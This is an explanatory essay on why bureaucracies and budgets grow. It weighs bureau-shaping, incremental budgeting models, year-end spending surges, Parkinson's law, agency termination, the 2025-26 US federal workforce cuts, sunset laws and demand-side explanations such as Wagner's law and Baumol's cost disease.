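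Marsh and colleagues consider whether senior officials wanted more policy work and misjudged what the reform would do, but say that many suspected how it would turn out. Interviews are imperfect evidence of motives, since people may misremember their reasons or prefer to describe themselves as public-spirited. But Dunleavy offered little direct evidence either. Vivien Lowndes, another critic, objected that he had listed what officials value without showing that they value it. Shaw also cites an earlier study by Oliver James that was more favorable to Dunleavy and named senior officials' wish for more policy work as a key factor in the British reforms.

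### Two departments in New Zealand

The New Zealand government elected in 1996 planned to merge the office that paid welfare benefits, part of the Department of Social Welfare, with the employment service, part of the Department of Labour. The reform gave both departments the same opportunity to shed services, but their officials wanted opposite things. Shaw studied the reform using 22 interviews and the departments' annual reports.

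Social Welfare's senior managers had wanted for some years to stop running services. In 1992 they had put each service into a separate unit, which later made the services easier to remove, and they argued strongly for the merger. In 1997 the department had 5,980 staff, nearly 18 percent of the country's public servants. By late 1999 it had lost its services to two new departments, leaving a policy ministry with fewer than 200 staff. Nearly all of the ministry's budget was core budget, as Dunleavy would predict.

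The Department of Labour fought to keep its employment service. Its officials believed that they would give worse policy advice if they lost touch with the people delivering the service. The department lost the service anyway, and 1,294 of its 2,196 staff moved to the new agency. Even then, Labour did not become a policy ministry. Only 52 of its remaining 843 staff worked in its policy unit, and its core budget fell from a third of its program budget to just under a quarter.

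Ministers limited what officials in either department could achieve. Officials in both wanted the merged agency to be more independent than an ordinary department, but the cabinet made it an ordinary department. In April 2001 a new government announced that it would merge the new department with the policy ministry, apparently without asking officials. The economist Gordon Tullock had written in a review of Dunleavy's book that politicians can stop officials from shaping a bureau as easily as they can stop them from expanding it.

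Shaw also cites a study of Australian city governments, where senior managers used contracting out to shed manual workers and hire more supervisors and professionals. This study and the Social Welfare case suggest that bureau-shaping happens, but the Department of Labour case shows that senior officials don't always want it.

### Power in another currency

Officials who give up a large service lose money and staff, but they may gain control. Social Welfare's officials advised the cabinet to apply a new work requirement to all working-age people on benefits, not only the long-term unemployed. The cabinet agreed, which raised the number of people covered from about 83,000 to 354,000. Giving such advice doesn't take thousands of staff. If officials shed services to have more say over policy, they are still seeking power in the sense defined earlier.

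But some of what Dunleavy's officials want isn't power. An interesting job in a small office may be pleasant, but it doesn't help an official achieve many different ends. An official who gives up a budget for more enjoyable work is giving up power.

It would also be too easy to count every choice as power-seeking. If Labour sought power by defending its staff and Social Welfare sought it by giving its staff away, no department's behavior could disprove the idea that officials seek power. Marsh and colleagues quote the political theorist Brian Barry's warning that economic theories can "explain everything by re-describing it". To avoid this, a researcher would have to decide beforehand what kind of power officials want and how to measure it, for instance by how often ministers take their advice. Britain's permanent secretaries would probably score low on this measure, since their role in policy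 shrank.

Both New Zealand departments acted deliberately. Social Welfare's managers prepared for years, and Labour's managers objected to a particular proposal because of what they expected to lose. Dunleavy thought junior officials were more likely to act out of habit. Senior officials hear early when the political mood changes and can adjust, while their juniors may keep pushing for growth after the cuts have begun.

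## How much budget growth comes from rules of thumb?

Dunleavy's junior officials, who keep pushing for growth after the cuts have begun, fit the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's account of budgeting. In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), he described federal budgeting as a set of customs for avoiding an impossible calculation. To budget from scratch, Congress would have to compare the value of another dollar for weather stations with that of another dollar for prisons, and repeat this for thousands of programs every year. Instead, everyone accepted last year's allocation, the budget base, and argued about how much to add.

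This way of working is called incrementalism. It also included an idea of "fair share", which Jones and Baumgartner describe in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005) as the expectation that agencies will share any increase roughly equally. They list three reasons for officials to work this way: small changes are easier to reverse, stable customs let people plan, and a system with many overlapping institutions pushes everyone toward compromise.

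Other customs governed the argument over the increase. Agencies asked for more than they needed because they expected a cut, and the appropriations committees cut because they expected padding. Suppose a federal office that maps rivers needs 100 million dollars and Congress customarily cuts a tenth from every request. If the office asks for 111 million, it gets about 100 million, but if it asks for only what it needs, it gets 90 million. The padding here only offsets the cut, and it would make the budget grow only if it were usually larger than the cut.

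Padding is still common. GFOA's *Budget Games* (2025), a report from an American association of government finance officers, calls it departments' most common tactic for getting more money. Kavanagh, Dutcher and Corbett (2025) attribute padding to competition among a local government's departments for the same funds. They describe it as a strategy, which suggests that departments do it deliberately. But a new director could inherit both the padding and the expected cut without working out either.

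### Two rules that double a budget

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966), in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, turned these customs into equations. Let $x_t$ be the amount an agency requests in year $t$ and $y_t$ the amount Congress appropriates. In the simplest version,

$$x_t = \beta y_{t-1} + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = \alpha x_t + \eta_t.$$

The agency requests a fixed multiple, $\beta$, of last year's appropriation, and Congress grants a fixed fraction, $\alpha$, of the request. The terms $\xi_t$ and $\eta_t$ stand for everything unusual about a particular year, such as a flood or a scandal. In an ordinary year, the budget is therefore $\alpha\beta$ times the previous year's budget.

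Suppose the river office always requests 110 percent of last year's appropriation and Congress always grants 96 percent of the request. Since 1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056, the budget grows by 5.6 percent a year.

| Year | Request (millions of dollars) | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100.0 |
| 1 | 110.0 | 105.6 |
| 5 | 136.8 | 131.3 |
| 10 | 179.6 | 172.4 |
| 13 | 211.5 | 203.1 |

The budget doubles in about thirteen years, even if nobody intends it to. The office's staff follow a custom when they request money, and members of Congress can truthfully say that they have cut every request. But if prices rise by 4 percent a year, most of the growth is inflation, and the office's purchasing power takes about 45 years to double.

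The result also depends on a narrow margin. If Congress granted 90 percent of each request instead of 96, the same office would shrink by 1 percent a year. An agency could protect itself by asking for more after a cut, so Davis and colleagues tested a second rule:

$$x_t = \beta_1 y_{t-1} + \beta_2 (y_{t-1} - x_{t-1}) + \chi_t, \qquad \beta_2 < 0.$$

The expression in parentheses is negative when Congress grants less than the agency requested, so a negative $\beta_2$ makes the agency's next request larger. If $\beta_1$ is 1.1 and $\beta_2$ is −0.5, the agency adds back half of last year's cut.

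| Share of request that Congress grants | Yearly growth with the simple rule | Yearly growth when the office adds back half the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 96% | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| 90% | −1% | 4% |
| 80% | −12% | −2% |

Under the second rule, the office keeps growing even if Congress cuts every request by a tenth. A clerk could apply this rule using only last year's two figures, without any strategy. Under a third rule, the agency ignores what Congress granted and requests a fixed multiple of its own last request. Davis and colleagues expected that multiple to exceed one, because an agency that favors its own programs should ask for more over time.

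### What the federal records showed

Davis and colleagues compared these rules with the requests and appropriations of more than half of the government's non-defense agencies from 1947 to 1963. They found that such simple equations summarized each agency's results accurately. Some agencies' figures fitted one steady rule for several years and then shifted to another, so the researchers also tested for the year of the shift.

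They also looked for more calculating behavior. One equation described an agency that knew how Congress would decide and allowed for it in its request. Another described an agency whose officials knew members of Congress well enough to predict how this year would differ from a normal one. Neither behavior appeared in the agencies they investigated. Niskanen's official works out the most the sponsor will pay, so he would presumably have used whatever he could learn about Congress. The absence of such behavior is therefore some of the best evidence that budget requests follow habit.

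The record covers only seventeen years, though, and splitting it at a break leaves even fewer years to support each rule. For the Bureau of the Census and the Office of Education, the simplest request rule fitted best over the whole period, but the third rule fitted the later years better when the researchers split the record. Most of the request figures also reflect decisions by both the agency and the president's staff, because the requests had already passed through the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office. The researchers could obtain the agencies' original proposals for only eight smaller units.

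Davis and colleagues claimed only that the decisions resembled those that simple rules would produce. Winter warned that a formula can describe the results of government budgeting even if nobody involved admits to using one.

### What a close fit leaves out

A budget rule can fit the totals very well and still explain little about the changes from year to year. Suppose an agency's budget over five years is 100, 97, 109, 111 and 121 million dollars, and an economist predicts each year's budget by adding 5 percent to the previous year's.

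| Actual budget | Predicted budget | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 105.0 | −3 | +5.0 |
| 109 | 101.9 | +12 | +4.9 |
| 111 | 114.5 | +2 | +5.5 |
| 121 | 116.6 | +10 | +5.6 |

Every prediction is within about 8 percent of the actual total. But the rule predicts an increase of around 5 million every year, while the actual changes range from a cut of 3 million to an increase of 12 million. The predicted totals are close mostly because each year's budget is usually close to the previous year's, which would also be true if officials thought hard about every change.

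Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp objected in 1973 that agency totals hide what happens to individual programs. In the Atomic Energy Commission, some programs prospered while others declined, even when the agency as a whole changed little. A steady total may therefore result from hard fights over priorities. The political scientist John Padgett criticized the model's account of how officials decide. In his alternative, which is close to Simon's satisficing, an official starts from last year's figure and considers one option after another until one is acceptable. This search usually produces a small change, but a tight spending limit can make the official reject many options and settle on a large change.

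The original researchers also moved on from fixed rules in a follow-up, *Towards A Predictive Theory of Government Expenditure*, which treats budgeting as a political process that responds to economic and social conditions. Malachowski, Bookheimer and Lowery (1987), in *The Theory of the Budgetary Process*, note that later research found considerable changes in the roles agencies and committees played. If the people who request and cut budgets no longer behave as they did in the 1950s, the old multiples are a poor guide to their future decisions.

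### Long calm and sudden jumps

Jones and Baumgartner tested incrementalism by looking at the whole range of budget changes. If each year's budget is last year's plus steady growth and many small, unrelated influences, then

$$\frac{P_t - P_{t-1}}{P_{t-1}} = k + v_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the budget, $k$ is the usual growth rate and $v_t$ is a random component. The yearly percentage changes should form a bell curve around $k$, with many moderate changes and almost no extreme ones.

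In American federal spending from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation, far more programs than a bell curve would predict hardly changed from the year before, and far more grew or shrank enormously. Researchers found the same pattern in American cities, Texas school districts, Danish local governments, and the national budgets of Britain and Germany. This pattern of long stability with occasional jumps is called punctuated equilibrium.

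Jones and Baumgartner explain this pattern by the limits of attention. Suppose a city council ignores complaints about a bridge until twelve have piled up, and three arrive each year. It spends nothing on the bridge for three years, then responds to all twelve complaints in the fourth. Jones and Baumgartner simulated a similar process over a million periods, in which small signals got only a partial response and the rest built up. The simulated budgets had the same tall peak and long tails as real ones, though the real ones were more extreme. Baumgartner (2009) finds that extreme changes are more common in institutions where decisions are harder to make, which fits this explanation.

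Jones and Baumgartner overstate their case in saying that any shape other than a bell curve rules out incrementalism as the whole explanation. They pooled many programs because each had too short a record to study alone. Suppose each program's yearly changes follow a bell curve, but typically vary by 5 percentage points in nine programs out of ten and by 50 points in the tenth. Kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values matter, is 3 for any single bell curve but about 25 for this mixture. Differences between steady programs could therefore produce some of the pattern.

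The exact shape of the distribution of budget changes is also uncertain. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) compared budgets in several countries and argued that the changes follow a power law, a formula in which changes become rarer at a particular, fairly slow rate as they get larger. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, 2019) retested this claim on 204 changes in American spending, only 60 of them large enough for the main test. A power law was possible, but other curves with long tails fitted about as well. The finding that large jumps are too common for a bell curve holds whichever of these curves is right.

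### How much of the growth is habit?

The budget of the typical American program has grown by about 4 percent a year since 1947, according to Jones and Baumgartner. A habit of padding requests could produce this growth, but so could a growing economy or a legal formula that ties spending to the number of people who qualify. At 4 percent a year, a budget takes about 18 years to double, but a single large increase can double it in one, so a few decisions can matter more than decades of routine requests.

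Federal spending rose from about $82 billion in 1961 to $500 billion in 1979. In *Modelling the U.S. Federal Spending Process*, Dempster and Wildavsky (1980) attribute the large increases mainly to social and welfare programs, which expanded because people across the country widely agreed that they should. Agencies' habit of asking for a little more each year can't explain these political choices.

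Habits affected what happened after budgets grew. Dempster and Wildavsky found that spending fell much less in lean periods than it had risen before them, so each new round of growth started from a higher base. A program that grows by 10 percent in a good year and shrinks by 3 percent in a bad one ends up almost 7 percent larger. Agencies also tended to treat the spending limits they received from the president's budget office as guaranteed minimums.

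But a rule of thumb can also hold a budget down. Officials used shortcuts for both domestic and military spending. During much of the postwar period, a few officials first estimated military spending by subtracting fixed costs and domestic programs from expected revenue, and the military got roughly what was left. Its spending stayed nearly constant after inflation from the end of the Korean War to the late 1970s, apart from a temporary rise during the Vietnam War.

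### The last week of September

Most federal agencies have to commit their yearly funds by September 30 or return them to the Treasury. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week earlier in the year.

An earlier version, Liebman and Mahoney (2013), covers 14.6 million contracts signed between 2004 and 2009. Every major agency had a year-end surge, which was especially large for construction, office furniture and computer equipment, which agencies can often buy at short notice. A former purchasing officer on the West Coast recalled that every September 30 at 9 p.m., when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast, someone there would call to ask if he could use any money in his remaining three hours. Contracts under $100,000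 did rise by 75 percent in the Pacific time zone on the last day of the fiscal year.

Technology projects that began in the last week also received worse ratings. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017) reports that about 26 percent of them fell into the two lowest rating categories, compared with 3 percent of projects from the rest of the year. A few large failures probably account for much of this gap. In the 2013 version, which divides the ratings differently, the gap was far wider when projects were weighted by cost than when each counted equally (10.6 percent against 5.7).

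Liebman and Mahoney explain the year-end rush mainly by precaution. Suppose the parks department has 1.2 million dollars a year for repairs and fears a storm. It spends 80,000 dollars a month instead of 100,000, so if no storm comes, it has 320,000 dollars left for the last month. It then spends four times its usual amount, some of it on repairs that hardly matter, because it would otherwise lose the money. Liebman and Mahoney think agencies' efforts to protect their power could add to the rush, since a legislature may take unspent money as a sign that an agency needs less. In their model, the agency always gains from spending more and, unlike Congress, ignores what the money costs the public. It would therefore welcome a larger budget, but the rush happens even if this year's spending has no effect on next year's budget.

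The Department of Justice is an exception that helps to test this, because since 1992 it has been able to carry over some unspent money for technology and related projects. If the department spent evenly all year, the last week would account for 1.9 percent of its spending.

| Share of yearly spending in the last week | Technology | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
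| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The September surge nearly disappears for the one kind of spending where the Justice Department can carry money over, while the rest of its budget follows the same pattern as other departments'. The department's behavior depends on the rule for each pot of money, so neither a general habit of rushing in September nor a general desire to spend can explain the difference. The finding is also evidence against fear of a smaller budget as the main cause at Justice, because carrying money over shows Congress that the department didn't need it that year.

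Even so, the exception doesn't prove that officials work out the best use of each dollar. The contracts date from at least twelve years after the rule changed, long enough for staff to develop a new habit that suited it. Records from 1992 and 1993 would be more useful, because the surge should have shrunk almost at once if officials were calculating, but faded over several years if they were following habit. The evidence on quality is much weaker, because only one of the department's fifteen technology projects began in the last week, though that project had the highest rating.

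An agency can also keep resources by carrying money over. The Justice Department saved $1.8 billion this way between 1994 and 2006, and Senator Tom Coburn complained that it should have returned unneeded money to taxpayers. Rushing to spend money and saving it both protect resources, so both count as power-seeking under the definition used here, although a cautious manager with no interest in power might do either.

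The new rule works only if Congress doesn't take the savings back. If Congress cut next year's budget by a dollar for every dollar saved, an agency might as well spend the money in September. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that an agency certain to keep its savings could do work of the same value with 13 percent less money, and that even a 25 percent chance of keeping them would bring more than half of that benefit.

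Private companies have the same problem. Chicago Booth's *How the Budgeting Tail Wags the Corporate Dog* describes research in which advertising managers with money left over raised spending by an average of 44 percent in the four weeks before the budget was reset. Those who had used up their budgets cut spending sharply. Advertisements bought with the surplus brought in 62 percent less revenue.

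### Starting from zero

If the budget base lets old decisions survive without review, one remedy is to abolish the base. Under zero-base budgeting, a department has to justify all of its spending every year, as if none of its programs existed yet. In theory, this replaces reusing past decisions with looking for the best budget directly.

The US Department of Agriculture tried zero-base budgeting in 1962. Wildavsky and Arthur Hammann interviewed officials afterwards and found that it had taken a great deal of work and changed the budget very little. Wildavsky was not a neutral judge, since he had argued that people can't budget this way. But the difficulty he described is real. Many programs rest on laws that an agency can't change, and officials who have to defend everything at once have less time to examine the few items open to question.

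Jimmy Carter introduced zero-base budgeting in Georgia as governor and extended it to federal agencies as president in 1977. The Reagan administration dropped it in 1981. In practice, federal agencies didn't start from zero. They described what they could do at several levels of funding, and commonly set the lowest level at a fixed percentage of their current spending.

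## Do staffs, rules and agencies outgrow their purpose?

An agency that treats most of this year's spending as fixed also keeps most of its staff, whether or not they still have enough to do. In *Parkinson's Law* (1955), a satirical essay in The Economist, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson argued that the number of officials would rise at much the same rate even if their work disappeared.

### How one official becomes seven

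Parkinson imagined a civil servant, A, who feels overworked. A could resign but would lose a pension. A could share the work with an equal, B, but B would compete for A's next promotion. So A asks for two subordinates, C and D, because a single assistant would soon look like A's equal and successor. When C complains of overwork, A gets C two assistants, and gets D two as well to keep the peace.

Seven people now do what A once did alone. They stay busy passing each letter around and correcting one another's drafts. A works later than ever and sends the same reply one person would have written.

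Official A deliberately chooses subordinates over a rival to improve the chance of promotion, much as Niskanen's officials pursue larger budgets. Nobody plans or wants the extra paperwork, but it makes everyone feel overworked, which leads to the next request for staff.

Parkinson's best-known evidence came from the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy.

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
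| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

The Colonial Office also grew, from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, although the empire was shrinking by the end of that period. Parkinson put the usual staff growth at about 5.75 percent a year and joked that it would always fall between 5.17 and 6.56 percent.

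Parkinson's figures are weaker evidence for his law than they appear. He calculated annual growth by dividing the total increase by the number of years, which ignores compounding. With compounding, the number of Admiralty officials grew by about 4.2 percent a year, not 5.6. He also limited his law to departments not at war, but his Admiralty figures run from 1914 to 1928, which includes all of the First World War. At the Colonial Office, more than half of the added staff arrived between 1939 and 1947, a period he left out of his growth rate. Staff numbers may simply have risen in an emergency and not fallen back afterwards.

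Parkinson also gives a figure of 8,118 for the Admiralty staff in 1935 but doesn't explain whom it includes. Admiralty officials and dockyard officials together numbered 8,127 in 1928. If the two totals cover the same jobs, the staff didn't grow in those seven years of peace.

A few weeks after the essay appeared, a member of Parliament asked the chancellor, R. A. Butler, to make sure that departments understood the essay's new law. According to Hansard (1955), the record of parliamentary debates, Butler replied that the non-industrial civil service had shrunk by some 50,000 people since October 1951.

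### Testing the law

Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, turned the mechanism into equations. Let $p$ be the share of junior officials who win promotion each year, $r$ the number of new subordinates that each promotion brings, and $\gamma$ the share of officials who quit. Leaving out retirement, the number of junior officials changes each year by a factor of

$$1 - \gamma + (r-1)p.$$

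If 5 percent of junior staff are promoted each year, 1 percent quit and each promotion brings in two subordinates, the junior staff grows by 4 percent a year. If each promotion brings in only one, it shrinks by 1 percent. The growth Parkinson describes therefore depends on his claim that subordinates come in pairs. The model suggests that a sponsor could stop the growth by limiting new posts, without changing what officials want, but it doesn't test whether real promotions work this way.

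Parkinson's law badly overpredicts the growth of the US federal workforce as a whole. Kettl (2026), in *The number of federal employees is down*, finds that the workforce was about the same size at the start of 2025 as under Ronald Reagan in the 1980s, although the population and federal spending had grown greatly. At the law's rate of 5.75 percent a year, the workforce would have grown more than ninefold in forty years. The count excludes contractors, so some growth may have been off the payroll.

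Administrators could make up a rising share of a workforce even if its total size stayed the same. *The Scalability, Efficiency and Complexity of Universities and Colleges* (2019) describes a common hypothesis that bureaucracy grows out of proportion in larger organizations because they do more kinds of work and have more people to monitor. In *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024) studied how the number of managers and other coordinators varies with size in companies, federal agencies, universities and other systems.

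Their model starts with conflicts between pairs of people. Ten people form 45 pairs, but twenty form 190, so in a small group where everyone deals with everyone else, the number of coordinators needed grows faster than the group. Dividing people into departments removes most of those pairs. The model predicts that the number of coordinators in large, divided organizations will grow in proportion to size or more slowly, and the data fit this prediction. This is evidence against runaway administration, although organizations of every size could still have more managers than they need.

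### Why new rules become rarer

Schulz (1998) tracked rule-making at a large American research university and found that the more rules it had, the fewer new ones it produced. This might seem surprising, since rules add no salaries and so could be expected to pile up even more readily than staff.

Suppose a university faces 100 kinds of problem, ten of which come up in any given year. Whenever its staff meet a problem that no rule covers, they work out a response and write it down as a rule, so that they can reuse it when the problem recurs. In the first year they write ten rules. Once they have 50, existing rules cover about half of the year's problems, so they write about five more that year. Once they have 90, they write about one a year.

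Schulz argues that people learn less when they handle more and more situations by following a rule, because they get less experience of new situations. The number of rules also keeps rising unless somebody repeals old ones. The evidence comes from one university, which can't represent every organization.

Organizations write some of their rules in response to outside rules. *Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) uses archives and interviews to study how national and supranational rules led Gasunie, a Dutch gas company, to add its own. This kind of growth in rules can reflect pressure from regulators rather than a habit of writing rules.

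### Are government agencies immortal?

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) that 148 of the 175 American federal agencies operating in 1923 still existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Of the 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports this share as 59 percent, although Lewis's article gives 62 percent.

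Much of the difference comes from how they counted. Kaufman compared lists of agencies from two dates, so he missed any that were created and closed in between. For example, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995, so a comparison of lists from 1970 and 2000 would miss it. Kaufman also studied only agencies inside executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

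An agency's risk of termination also varies with its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, find that the risk peaks about five years after an agency starts. Many of Kaufman's agencies had passed that point before his study began, whereas Lewis followed his from their creation.

It also depends on what counts as an ending. Lewis left out agencies that only changed their names or moved whole into a larger agency. But he counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and function all changed, even if its staff and some of its tasks continued. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining work. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorized it. Agencies are therefore less durable than Kaufman's count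 suggests, but Lewis's count may understate how long the government's powers last.

Lewis found that agencies were more likely to be terminated when their opponents won control of Congress or the White House. James, Petrovsky and colleagues similarly found that, between 1989 and 2012, British ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed. If poor performance doesn't make termination more likely, termination can't favor efficient routines the way bankruptcy might. It could favor routines that help an agency win support from both parties, but neither study tests this.

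### A charity that had beaten its disease

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. It became known as the March of Dimes, after its fundraising campaign. The foundation paid for much of the work behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a large trial showed to be effective in 1955. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957. The foundation had nearly achieved its purpose but still had a national staff, thousands of local chapters and a famous yearly appeal.

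The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), before the foundation had announced what it would do next. He expected it to take up a new cause, a process he called the succession of goals. Many volunteers already saw the foundation as more than a campaign against one disease. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis, and it later concentrated on the health of mothers and babies.

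This resembles Penrose's account of Hercules after the First World War. Success had left the foundation with people and skills it no longer fully needed, and its leaders looked for another use for them. They chose this deliberately, though the volunteers' habit of collecting money every January made the choice easier. It protected the foundation's resources but may also have benefited the public, since building another volunteer network from nothing would have taken years.

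A new activity doesn't always save an organization. The Townsend movement campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s and lost much of its support after Congress created Social Security. In 1955, the sociologist Sheldon Messinger described how its leaders turned to social events and selling products such as vitamins while membership kept falling. Charities that found a second cause are easier to remember than those that failed to, so we can't judge from the March of Dimes how often a new cause saves a charity.

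### When agencies turn work down

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often care more about autonomy than about larger budgets, so they may turn down tasks that come with money. By autonomy he meant enough independence to do a distinctive job without rivals or interference. He wrote that executives who want it should avoid tasks far from their agency's main work, be wary of joint projects, and stay away from work that would divide or anger the groups they depend on.

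For decades J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, resisted taking responsibility for drug cases, even though they would have justified more agents and a larger budget. Drug investigators handle a lot of cash and work closely with informers, and Hoover feared that this would corrupt his agents and ruin the bureau's reputation. The FBI began to share responsibility for federal drug enforcement only in 1982, ten years after his death.

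Hoover was clearly thinking ahead when he refused drug cases, since an FBI that accepted every new task out of habit would have taken them much earlier. His refusal is evidence against the idea that agencies take whatever they can get. He may still have wanted power, because independence is a form of control, and the FBI's good reputation helped him get money from Congress. Wilson's evidence consists of cases like this one, so it can't show how often agencies refuse work.

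### The federal cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce. It froze most hiring, dismissed some recent hires, ordered agencies to prepare layoffs, and offered employees months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, shows that all 22 large agencies it covers had fewer staff in January 2026 than in December 2024.

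| | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4,273 | 2,326 | −45.6% |
| Treasury | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26.1% |
| Defense (civilians) | 778,188 | 695,248 | −10.7% |
| Veterans Affairs | 480,075 | 445,256 | −7.3% |
| Homeland Security | 231,337 | 229,342 | −0.9% |
| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% |

About 378,000 people left these agencies and 127,000 joined. Of those who left, 83 percent resigned or retired and 2 percent were formally laid off. Homeland Security hired nearly as many people as it lost because the hiring freeze allowed exceptions for immigration enforcement.

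The workforce has changed much less since then. GAO had counted a net loss of nearly 256,000 by early January. *Workforce Changes*, from OPM, the government's personnel office, puts the net loss between January 20, 2025 and September 2026 at 258,108, although some Defense Department data are incomplete. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, finds that people are leaving at about the usual rate in 2026 and hiring is still about a quarter below normal.

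Agencies have refilled some jobs. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an analysis that OPM disputes. OPM also pointed out that, on the same figures, agencies had not replaced about 85 percent of the people who resigned under the programs.

Federal spending kept rising, growing by 4 percent to $7.01 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). In fiscal 2026, when most of the departed employees were off the payroll, it rose another 6 percent to $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Interest and other debt-service costs accounted for $144 billion of that $386 billion increase. In fiscal 2025, spending on Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid had grown by a combined $249 billion as benefits, enrollment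 and medical costs rose.

Even a large cut in staff saves little relative to federal spending. If each of the 256,000 lost positions had cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, the saving would be about $38 billion a year, or half a percent of the total. More than half of the 87 percent drop in the Education Department's outlays in fiscal 2025 came from a one-time entry for changes to student loans.

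The cuts show that a determined president can shrink the workforce quickly. They are weaker evidence about what a determined sponsor can do, because the sponsor is Congress, which grants the money. CBPP's *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from a think tank critical of the cuts, notes that the administration began them without congressional approval. In November 2025 Congress barred agencies from using federal funds for layoffs until the end of January and canceled those they had begun since October 1. It is also too early to know whether the workforce will grow back under a different president.

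### Laws that set an end date

Sunset laws close an agency on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by the early 1980s. Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and many of the agencies that closed were small.

Texas kept its sunset law, and its legislature has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged or transferred the work of about 50 more. Most agencies survive their reviews, though often with changes. A deadline works best when legislators already want to abolish an agency. In 1978 Congress set an end date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes, and the board closed on schedule at the start of 1985. By then Congress had also deregulated the airlines, which left the board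 with little to do.

A deadline can also give power to people who don't want to close anything. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the state medical board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had held up the renewal to force a special session on other bills. The governor called one, and legislators soon voted to keep the board running. As in Oregon's school votes, the threat of closure helped whoever controlled the proposal.

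## How can planned growth be told apart from growth by habit, selection or demand?

An institution can grow because someone planned it, because a routine produced the growth, because growing organizations displaced others, or because people want more of what it does. Demand is the explanation to rule out first, because a government that only gave voters what they asked for might also have grown a great deal. Demand can also keep an institution in place. Texas kept its medical board partly because somebody has to license doctors.

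### Growth that the public asked for

The German economist Adolph Wagner argued in the late nineteenth century that governments take a rising share of national income as countries industrialize. Crowded, complicated societies need more courts and inspectors, and richer people want more schooling and welfare. In modern terms, Wagner's law holds if demand for public services rises by more than 1 percent whenever income rises by 1 percent. Suppose demand rises by 1.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, and incomes grow by 2 percent a year. Public spending then grows by 2.6 percent a year, and a government that starts out spending 20 percent of national income spends about 27 percent after fifty years.

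The long-run record roughly fits Wagner's law. *Public Spending in the 20th Century* (Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht, 2000) estimates that average government spending in industrial countries rose from about 11 percent of GDP around 1870 to about 45 percent in the mid-1990s. But Dick Durevall and Magnus Henrekson (2011), who studied Britain and Sweden from early industrialization onward, found support for the law only over roughly a century ending in the mid-1970s. Income also can't explain why the French government spends well over half of GDP and the American government under two-fifths, since Americans are richer.

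Even where spending does rise with income, as Wagner's law predicts, the cause could be Niskanen's officials taking as much as they can get. The bench office's budget rose whenever the council valued repairs more, and a richer council would probably value them more.

### Paying more for the same parks

A public service can cost more every year without doing more because of what economists call Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol and William Bowen described the problem in the 1960s, when they studied the performing arts. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in factories, where output per worker keeps rising.

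Suppose that factory workers' productivity and everyone's wages rise by 2 percent a year after inflation, while a gardener can look after only as much grass as before.

| | Today | In 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Mowers made per factory worker | 100 | 200 |
| Labor cost of a mower | $400 | $400 |
| City gardeners | 50 | 50 |
| Gardeners' total pay | $2 million | $4 million |

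The parks department's wage bill has doubled, but it has no more staff or land. It has gained no power in the sense used here, though a researcher who looked only at its budget would think it had.

The cost disease doesn't by itself raise the government's share of income. If the gardeners are 5 percent of the city's workers and earn the average wage, they receive 5 percent of its wages in both years. Their share rises to 10 percent if residents, who now have twice as many mowers, also want twice as much parkland, because the city then needs 100 gardeners instead of 50.

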